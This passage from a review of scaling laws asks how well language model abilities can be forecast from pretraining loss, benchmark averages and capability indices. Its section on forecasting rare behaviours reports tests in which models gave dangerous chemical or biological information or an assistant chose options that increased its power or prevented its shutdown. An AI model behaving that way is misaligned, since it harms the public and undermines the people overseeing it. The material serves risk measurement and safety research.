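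The extrapolation is short, though, compared with Marin's loss forecasts, which covered a 300-fold increase in compute with errors of 0.2% to 1%. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too erratic. They report that the forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. The formula therefore describes how a score grows after it starts to rise, but not when the rise starts. The formula also depends on the training text. When the team trained models only on general web text, the models' scores on code and mathematics fell to chance.

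A similar forecast had already succeeded over a much larger increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average was predictable even though some individual problems didn't get steadily easier as models grew.

Another approach keeps the loss but changes how it weights the tokens. An ordinary average gives a comma the same weight as the result of a calculation, although predicting the comma is much weaker evidence that a model can do arithmetic. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, used a small language model to give every token in 550 example texts an importance weight for a particular task. They adjusted the weights until the weighted loss, passed through an S-shaped curve, matched the scores of existing models as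 closely as possible. For a set of reasoning problems, the tokens with the largest weights were ones that a model could predict only by following the earlier steps.

The team fitted the weights on the smaller members of several model families and tested them on larger models. On MMLU, the typical error fell from about 15 points with the plain average to about 4 with the weighted one. On GSM8K, it fell from 27 to 8. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, the plain average did slightly better, with an error of 5.6 points compared with 6.7.

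This method takes the large model's own token losses as input, so it converts measurements of an existing model into a task score. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would also have to forecast its weighted loss. The weighting makes the loss noisier, because it effectively relies on fewer tokens. In the MMLU result, the gain in relevance clearly outweighed the added noise.

Hu and colleagues replaced fixed formulas with a neural network, NeuNeu, trained on 9,504 records of how models' task scores had changed during training. NeuNeu takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run, along with the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. They tested it on new seeds, new training text and other model families, including models of up to 12 billion parameters, though none in its training data had more than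 1 billion.

Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve for each task from the average loss. The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison, because they used the true loss at every later point in the run instead of a forecast of it. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of pairs, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. Its error ranged from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ. On BoolQ, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 7.0 points.

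Most of NeuNeu's gain over the logistic laws came from using how the task score had been changing and from letting the curve take any shape. A version given only the earlier task scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Adding the token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%, or roughly 0.16 points, while adding the average loss instead gave no benefit. Hu and colleagues explained NeuNeu's success partly by saying that averaging the loss throws away useful information about individual tokens, but that information played only a modest role in their own comparison.

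NeuNeu is also of limited use to a developer planning a large run, because it needs task scores from the first fifth of that run, whereas OpenAI and Marin forecast the loss of their large models from smaller ones alone. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on tasks where the model picks from a list of answers, and they caution that tasks where the model has to write the answer may behave differently.

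## What models with the same loss share and where they differ

Suppose two models predict a text of two tokens. One has losses of 1 and 3 nats, and the other has a loss of 2 nats on both. Both models have an average loss of 2 nats, but the first gave the tokens probabilities of 37% and 5%, while the second gave them about 14% each. Anyone who sees only the average can't tell the two models apart.

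A test on hundreds of millions of tokens can hide far more differences between models. Suppose 0.01% of the tokens depend on knowing chemistry. A model that is one nat worse than another on each of these tokens gives the right token only 37% as much probability, but its average loss is only 0.0001 nats higher. That is an eighth of the standard error estimated earlier for a test on 660 million tokens, and a tiny advantage on the other tokens would cancel it.

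So equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities. In practice, models that learned from the same text are more alike than this arithmetic requires.

### Models trained on the same text

The quantization model offers a possible explanation. If networks learn skills in order of how often they are used, the reducible loss depends only on how many skills a network has learned. Two networks trained on the same text and with the same loss would have the same skills, whatever their size or design.

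The broadest test of this comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared two very different designs: Llama, a transformer like most language models, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward. They trained versions with up to about 420 million parameters, added some published models, and collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to ten multiple-choice tests. A curve of this form fitted the relation between the two:

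answer loss = f + K × (text loss − e)^q

Here e is the lowest loss the models could reach on the text, f is the lowest they could reach on the answers, and K and q are fitted constants.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the number of parameters, the context length or the optimizer's settings, the checkpoints stayed on the same curve relating text loss to answer loss. Replacing Llama with Mamba moved the curve only slightly. A small model late in training and a larger one early in training could therefore have the same text loss and about the same answer loss.

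Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it in their work on small models. If it holds, a developer can compare two designs by their loss alone, because the design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the matching abilities with less compute. They checked it on their pre-norm and post-norm networks with tests easy enough for small models, such as the science questions in ARC-Easy. Accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs.

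Qin and colleagues found the same pattern among their runs on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. When they plotted average accuracy on five tests against loss, all the runs fell on one curve. Their small models did little better than chance on harder tests such as GSM8K, so for those tests they measured the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy and again found a single curve.

These results support a narrower claim than Lourie and colleagues' claim that loss "fully captures capability" when the data stays the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, and a model can lower that loss without scoring higher, because the score also depends on the wrong answers. Their Mamba models never beat chance on two of the tests, although the curve fitted those models' answer losses well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues, mostly averaged over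 several tests, which can hide differences on a single test. They leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike. They also cite an exception. Saunshi and colleagues started with a small network and added layers during training, and this markedly changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

Even a perfect correspondence between loss and test scores wouldn't make abilities easy to forecast. A developer might predict from small runs that a large model will reach a loss of 2.0. To find the matching test score, the developer needs an earlier model that trained on the same text and reached the same loss. But developers build their largest models to reach losses that no earlier model has reached, so they have to extrapolate the relationship between loss and score too.

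### Changing the training text

Changing the training text had the largest effect in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments. They trained the same model designs on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. At every model size they tried, models trained on different collections had clearly different answer losses at the same text loss.

Suppose, for example, that the test text is 90% prose and 10% computer code, and that two models of the same design were trained on different mixes of the two.

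| | Trained mostly on prose | Trained on more code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on prose | 2.20 | 2.35 |
| Loss on code | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| Average loss | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Typical probability per token of code | 7% | 26% |

The averages are equal because the second model is slightly worse on 90% of the tokens and much better on the other 10%. It would write much better programs. In the quantization model, the second mix moved programming skills up the list, so the network learned them before some of the skills needed for prose.

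Some changes to the training text matter much less. Published models trained on the full Pile lay on the same curve as models trained on a version without duplicate documents. Qin and colleagues' paraphrases didn't move their curve either, even though the paraphrasing model had rewritten documents as questions, FAQs and tables. The relation may have held because the subject matter stayed much the same in both cases, but neither study tested this.

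The tokenizer had a moderate effect. The curve shifted even between two nearly identical tokenizers that handled the markers at the start and end of a text differently. Lourie and colleagues say the tokenizer doesn't disturb the correspondence, but the evidence they cite doesn't support this.

The dependence on data means that a lower loss reliably indicates progress only while the data stays fixed. Lourie and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most important limitation of small experiments. If a developer trains a small model on a new mix of text, they may not be able to tell from its loss whether the large model will be more useful, and scores on single tasks are often too irregular to extrapolate instead.

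### Runs that differ only by chance

Models with the same data and design can still differ because of the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give the best-known demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this in 100 separate runs, each starting from the same pretrained copy. The runs differed only in the starting values of a small added output layer and in the order of the examples.

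On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that call for attention to grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on a related set of tricky sentences used grammatical features, while the others did something close to comparing the words in the two sentences, regardless of order. Both groups scored nearly the same on the standard test. Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups' weights also lay in separate regions, with a barrier of higher loss between them, so further training on the same examples would be unlikely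 to turn one kind of model into the other.

The McCoy experiment measured accuracy rather than loss, and its random variation came after pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied the pretraining seed. They retrained five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, until they had ten runs of each. Every run used the same text and settings apart from the seed.

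Test scores were mostly steady across runs of the same size. On the four tests where every size beat chance, only two of the 50 runs scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training, so they stood out in their loss as well as their scores.

The models' individual answers varied much more between runs than their scores did. The team compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, kappa between runs of the same size was about 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models chose the same answer to roughly 62% of the questions (25% plus half of the remaining 75%). They disagreed on more than a third of the questions but got nearly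 the same score, because the questions that only one model got right were split almost evenly between the two. A score over many questions hides differences between runs, just as the loss hides differences between tokens.

Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were giving the same wrong answers at that point. As training continued, each run settled on its own answers.

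They also measured gender bias, for instance by counting how often a model preferred a male word in a sentence where either sex would fit. The results varied widely between seeds, but the team attributes most of the variation to small or badly written tests rather than to real differences in bias. A behaviour can therefore look unpredictable only because its test is poor.

The largest of these models is very small by current standards, and several of the harder tests were uninformative because models of every size scored at chance. The study shows that the random seed changes individual answers in small models, but it does not show how much the seed would change a frontier model's answers.

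Models with the same loss may also differ in which training passages they can recite word for word, because recitation barely affects the loss on held-out text unless that text contains copies of training passages. Each Pythia run trained on about 146 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. The share that a model can recite is an average over all of them, so it ought to be easier to forecast than whether the model will recite one particular page containing someone's phone number. Biderman and colleagues used the original Pythia models to study memorization, and van der Wal and colleagues suggest that their own runs, which used different document orders, could extend that work.

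### Why conduct in use is further from the loss

Pretraining loss describes a model before later training, but most users only use models after it. Later training rewards things other than predicting the next token, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. The 100 BERT models all started with the same pretraining loss, and later training still made them differ.

The held-out text also resembles the training text, while the situations in which a model is used may not. A company may give the model a role that no document describes, and a user may try hundreds of phrasings to get around a refusal. The tricky sentences in the McCoy experiment were also unlike the training examples, and the 100 models' results diverged on those sentences.

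Rare behaviour would barely show in an average even if the test text included it. Suppose a model gives a billion responses a day and does something harmful in one in a million of them, or a thousand times a day. If its loss on every token of those responses were 10 nats higher than on the others, the average loss would rise by 0.00001 nats, far below what a developer could measure.

Ordinary testing also has trouble with such rates. If one query in 10,000 triggers a failure, a test with 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, but 100,000 queries in use will almost certainly trigger it at least once. One failure in testing proves that the finished model can behave that way, but it is weak evidence of how often. One failure in 1,000 independent queries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, and that range assumes that the test queries resemble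 real ones. A single failure also can't show whether a larger model, or the same recipe with another seed, would do the same.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some rare behaviours can be forecast without averaging them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of only hundreds of queries to estimate how a finished model would behave over many thousands.

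Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. This gives more information than a yes or no, because a query that the model refuses once may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They estimate the probability from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers to the same query.

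Jones and colleagues then look only at the most dangerous queries. They use extreme-value theory, which hydrologists apply to rare floods. It describes the maximum of many draws, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and assume that the maximum score follows one of the three, the Gumbel distribution.

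With this assumption, the top scores form a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. In terms of the probability p, −ln p for the most dangerous query falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

The table shows a simplified example with two points instead of ten. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5, and it is forecast to fall by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

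| Number of queries | −ln p for the most dangerous query | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% | forecast |

This is a power law, like those for pretraining loss. When the unwanted output is one fixed piece of text, −ln p is the model's loss on it. Jones and colleagues use the resemblance to motivate their choice of the Gumbel distribution, reasoning that searching more queries for the worst one is a kind of optimization, as training is.

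The forecast line gives several measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once. Aggregate risk can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour is 63%.

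Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used a model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared these with the results on larger sets. In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and measured how often each led it to pick a misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its power or prevented its shutdown.

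For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
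| Aggregate risk, dangerous information (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The bell curve did worse because ordinary queries, which make up most of any test, determine its shape but reveal little about the few queries that matter. Its forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically wrong by a factor of about 10,000.

The better method's errors are still far larger than those of loss forecasts, which have come within 1%. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because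 they make a model look safer than it is.

With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the average error in worst-query risk fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Averaging the forecasts from many separate test sets roughly halved the error in behaviour frequency, which suggests that much of that error came from which queries happened to be in each test set. Averaging forecasts reduces the noise in estimates for the dangerous queries, which the usual averaging over queries would hide.

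Most of these results concern the probability of one exact answer or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained the key information. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

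*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a simpler formula for a related question. If a share s of queries is riskier than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent queries crosses it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at 0.1%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 queries. The study estimated the risks from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and applied them to the other 70%, so it extrapolated to only a little more than twice as many queries. When no test query crosses the threshold, the observed share is zero and the formula predicts no risk. Jones and colleagues' line is meant for that situation.

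The forecasting method depends on the test queries coming from the same source as the real ones. The researchers didn't test what happens when users change how they ask, although people who want to misuse a model learn from its refusals. They also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day.

A tester must also name the behaviour in advance and have a way to recognize it, so the method can't find behaviours nobody has thought of. It needs a finished model, because it extends that model's results to more queries, whereas loss forecasts extend small models' results to a larger one that doesn't exist yet. Neither method lets a developer predict before training how often a new model will misbehave.

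## Whether averaging over many tasks restores predictability

If the loss is easy to forecast because the peculiarities of many skills cancel, then an average over many task scores should be easier to forecast than the separate scores, and each added task should make the average more predictable. The evidence is good for the first prediction and weaker for the second. Both predictions would also hold if most tasks depended on the same underlying ability.

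### Seventeen tasks at once

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They used the two-stage method, forecasting the loss and then converting it into the average share of wrong answers across a set of tasks:

average error rate = h − k × exp(−c × loss)

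Here h, k and c are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. The team fitted the formula to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then forecast the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute.

The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate. For example, if a model got 40% of answers wrong and the forecast was 44%, the forecast missed by 10%.

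| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

Forecasts of the average beat almost every single-task forecast by a wide margin. That average covered the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by 10 points. When Gadre and colleagues averaged all 46 of their tasks, their forecast was still within 3% of the actual result. Only 39% of those 46 tasks followed a simple law in a later re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues.

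The smallest misses are partly luck. On an error rate of 50%, a miss of 0.05% is 0.025 percentage points. Even 17 tests of 2,000 questions each would measure the average only to within about 0.27 points, so no forecaster could reliably come that close. The same method missed by 3.6% on a smaller model that had trained for much longer.

Averaging over more tasks would also not have fixed a poorly fitted curve. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the forecast error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, although the tasks were the same. The models needed to fit the task formula required about 11 times as much compute as those needed for the loss, so even the average of 17 tasks was harder to forecast than the loss.

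To see how much the number of tasks mattered, the team removed them gradually, starting with those on which the models had beaten guessing by the least. They could remove about 40 of the 46 before the forecast error rose sharply. This fits the idea of cancellation, which is weak when few tasks remain, but it is a poor test of that idea. Because of the removal order, the smallest sets differed from the full set in the kind of task as well as the number. The full set also included tasks on which the models were still guessing. Scores that don't change are easy to forecast, so including such tasks makes the average look more predictable without any cancellation.

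### A common factor

The rival explanation starts from a simple model of the scores. Suppose a model's score on task i depends on a general ability, g, that all the tasks share, and on something peculiar to that task, u_i:

score_i = b_i × g + u_i

The number b_i measures how strongly task i depends on g. If the u_i are unrelated, averaging over many tasks shrinks the contribution of the u_i and leaves g times the average b_i.

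For example, suppose errors in forecasting g move every score by about 3 points, and independent errors in forecasting each u_i move that task's score by about 8. A forecast of one task then misses by about 8.5 points, while a forecast of the average misses by 3.6 points with 17 tasks and 3.05 with 200. On this account, the average is easy to forecast only because g is, since averaging reduces the error from the u_i but not the error from g.

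Researchers can measure whether scores on different benchmarks move together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. One weighted sum of the scores captured nearly 80% of the differences between the models, compared with the roughly one eighth expected if the benchmarks were unrelated and equally variable. Three weighted sums together captured about 97%. Every benchmark had a positive weight in the first sum, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, to 0.55 for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They cite an earlier analysis by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards.

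That is strong evidence that scores move together, but weaker evidence for a single general ability, because the models varied greatly in size. Any two abilities that improve with size will be correlated across such models, just as height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren.

Many unrelated skills can also produce a common factor. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each task uses a random 500 of them. Any two tasks then share about 250 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, which gives a strong common factor even though no general ability exists. The quantization model is similar, because a network that learns more skills scores higher on many tasks at once. If g is itself a sum over many skills, its smoothness may still come from cancellation among the skills rather than among the tasks.

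Within each family of models built to one recipe, Ruan and colleagues found that the general factor, the first weighted sum, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Compute explained more than 90% of the variation in every family they plotted. Many families have only three to five model sizes, though, and a straight line easily fits so few points. The slopes also differed greatly, even between two families from Meta. Ten times the compute raised the sum by 0.52 for Llama-2 and by 0.13 for the older OPT. A developer who switched from one recipe to the other would have to fit a new line, as they would when forecasting loss.

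Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the formula more directly. They used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks, and split each model's performance into a general factor and a part specific to each benchmark. They measured how consistently each part improved with model size, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the effect of size varies between groups of models by as much as its average. Consistency was 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores, 0.97 for the general factor, and between 0.05 and 0.57 for the benchmark-specific parts. The figure for ordinary scores was calculated somewhat differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is large.

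BIG-bench illustrates the difference, since Vance found that one gain on a task there was a poor guide to the next. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its creators gathered more than 200 tasks partly to extrapolate what future models could do. Hardy's six benchmarks included BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of 23 of the most difficult tasks. Larger models did better on it, but almost entirely through the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 and lowered the part specific to BIG-Bench Hard by 0.05.

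Hardy and colleagues also found that the u_i are not independent. Using a chat template, which usually indicates that a developer has trained the model to follow instructions, was associated with a gain of 1.82 in the part specific to an instruction-following test and a loss of 1.03 in the part specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. An average over the six benchmarks would hide much of this trade-off, so a developer could forecast the average accurately and still be surprised by how the model follows instructions.

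### Epoch's index and FrontierMath

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the best-known average of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

score = S(a × (C − D))

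The function S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. This is the common-factor model with a curve added so that scores can level off at the top and bottom. Epoch fits C, D and a to the published scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. The trend has held up well. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch AI lists GPT-6 Astra, a model released that month, at 167.

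Some of this smoothness comes from how Epoch builds the index. The method gives each model a single score, so strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks end up in the errors of the fit. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The line that Epoch plots also includes only models that set a record when they came out, so it can never fall. It combines many developers' models, so one laboratory's disappointing release does not show if another laboratory soon does better. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks. The line's straightness over time is still a real finding, because the method does not use release dates.

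Scores on single benchmarks have moved much less evenly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, compared the best scores at the start of 2025 with those later in the year. The best score went from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over 100 fields, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On the logit scale, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was almost three times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

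The largest contrast is with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 and 97.6%, by GPT-6 Astra, 14 months later. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. Over nearly the same period, the index rose by 17 points at its usual pace.

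A steady rise in C can produce such a jump. Going from 5% to 97.6% is a gain of 6.65 on the logit scale. If the gain had come at a constant rate, the score would have passed 50% after about six months and 90% after about eleven. But a forecaster in July 2025 would also have needed to know the steepness of the benchmark's curve, a. If the curve had been half as steep, the same rise in C would have taken the score to only 59%, and if it had been a quarter as steep, to only 22%.

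Nobody can estimate a benchmark's steepness or difficulty well while nearly every model scores close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues placed Tier 4 well beyond the reach of models available in late 2025, but warned that, for this reason, their method probably overstated the difficulty of new benchmarks. A forecaster could therefore learn little from the steady trend in the index about when models would solve the Tier 4 problems.

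Growth in the index itself has also sped up. A forecast made in April 2024 at the old rate of 8 points a year would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which is more than a year of progress at the new rate. Adding benchmarks wouldn't have helped, because the acceleration raised the general ability behind most of them. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and in September 2026 it estimated growth of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

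The evidence for the exact date is weaker. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. It also dated the break to some months before the first reasoning models. But figures from METR, which uses a different method and measures how long a task AI systems can complete, also show progress speeding up in 2024.

### Pooling models instead of tasks

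Researchers can also pool many models on one task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to the score that 98% of models should fall below. The curve estimates the best score developers can reach with that much pretraining compute after fine-tuning and other later training. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, the estimate is 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

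Individual pretrained models scored erratically, and a model with more compute often did worse than one with less. The upper boundary of the scores rose much more consistently. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a curve for this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics the boundary kept moving up as developers found better ways to train for it, and on the instruction-following test it shifted less.

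However, a tolerance of 2 points is easy to meet. Even a curve set at a score of 100% for every model would meet it, because all the models would fall below the curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that penalizes curves set too high. On that measure, averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve's error was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. The boundary was fairly stable over time, but the researchers checked new models only within the range of compute that the older models covered, so the test didn't show whether the boundary would hold for larger models.

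### A pooled curve that hides its parts

*Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) studies neural networks that forecast the weather. Each network predicts 71 quantities, such as the temperature or wind at a particular height, six hours ahead. To forecast further, up to ten days, it repeatedly uses its latest prediction as the new starting point.

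A power law relating training compute to the forecast error pooled over all 71 quantities fitted almost perfectly for six-hour forecasts. The fit weakened for longer forecasts, was worst at around eight days, and then improved again. Each doubling of compute also reduced the pooled error by a steadily smaller percentage as forecasts lengthened from six hours to ten days.

When each quantity was fitted separately, the power law broke down at long range for several of them, including north–south wind near the ground, humidity high in the atmosphere and temperature at some heights. Kiefer and colleagues point out that a power law can fit the pooled error very well even when many of the individual quantities don't follow it.

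A poor fit doesn't necessarily mean a large forecasting error. Each fit was scored by the share of the variation in error it explained, and if extra compute barely changes the error for some quantity, there is little variation to explain. A forecaster could then do well by predicting no improvement. The pooled curve would still mislead anyone who used it for wind near the ground, because it predicts gains from extra compute that this quantity may not show.

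## The comparison with statistical mechanics

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains how large objects behave using the statistics of their particles. Its best-known success is explaining why a gas has a steady pressure, and people often use this example to explain why pretraining loss is predictable. Nobody can follow a single air molecule in a tyre, but a mechanic can read the tyre's pressure and expect the same reading a minute later. Physicists have also studied materials in which averaging fails, and these are as useful as the gas for understanding language models.

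### Why a gas has a steady pressure

Gas molecules push on the walls of their container when they bounce off them. The pressure is proportional to the number of molecules in each unit of volume times their average kinetic energy, the energy of their motion. Some molecules are much faster than others. In a gas at a fixed temperature, the standard deviation of one molecule's kinetic energy is 82% of the average. If the molecules are independent, the usual square-root rule gives the fluctuation in the pressure as a share of the pressure itself:

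relative fluctuation = 0.82/√N

With 100 molecules, the pressure would typically differ from its average by 8%. With 10^22 molecules, about as many as in 0.4 litres of air, the relative fluctuation is 8 × 10^−12. At atmospheric pressure, about 100,000 pascals, this is less than a millionth of a pascal. Lifting a pressure gauge by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre changes its reading by more than that. The standard error estimated earlier for the loss on 660 million tokens was about 0.04% of the loss, a relative error about 50 million times larger.

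The pressure also depends on conditions unrelated to the number of molecules. Energy has to be conserved. Molecules exchange energy when they collide, but the total, and therefore the average, stays the same unless heat flows in or out or something compresses the gas. The gas also has to have had time to settle into equilibrium. Just after someone opens a valve, the pressure differs across the container, so no single number describes it.

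The molecules' motions must also be only weakly correlated. A sound wave moves neighbouring molecules together, and ordinary conversation changes the air pressure by about 0.02 pascals, more than 20,000 times the random fluctuation in the example, although the number of molecules is the same.

Finally, physicists need a probability law over microscopic states, the combinations of the molecules' positions and speeds. A gas could in principle have its usual energy with every molecule flying at one wall. The standard law gives equal probability to all states with the same energy, and the states that look like an ordinary, evenly spread gas outnumber the others so heavily that nobody ever sees anything else. The figure of 82% also comes from this law.

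Averaging explains why a gas's pressure is steady, but not why it doubles when the volume halves. That follows from mechanics, because molecules in a smaller space hit the walls more often. In the same way, averaging over many skills can make the loss curve smooth without determining its exponent.

### Self-averaging and critical points

The molecules of a pure gas are interchangeable, so two containers of it at the same temperature and density behave alike. Many solids contain frozen disorder, such as impurities in random places, and no two samples have the same arrangement. These samples resemble training runs that differ only in their seeds. A quantity is self-averaging if its variation between samples, relative to its average value, shrinks to zero as the samples grow. Its value in one large sample is then close to its value in any other.

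Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, give the usual measure. Suppose a physicist makes many samples of the same size and measures a quantity X in each for long enough to average out the fluctuations from heat. The relative variance is:

R = (variance of X across samples)/(mean of X)²

X is self-averaging if R falls to zero as the samples get larger. The physicist Robert Brout explained why this usually happens. A large sample can be divided into blocks that barely influence one another. The value of X for the whole sample is the average of nearly independent block values, so R falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks.

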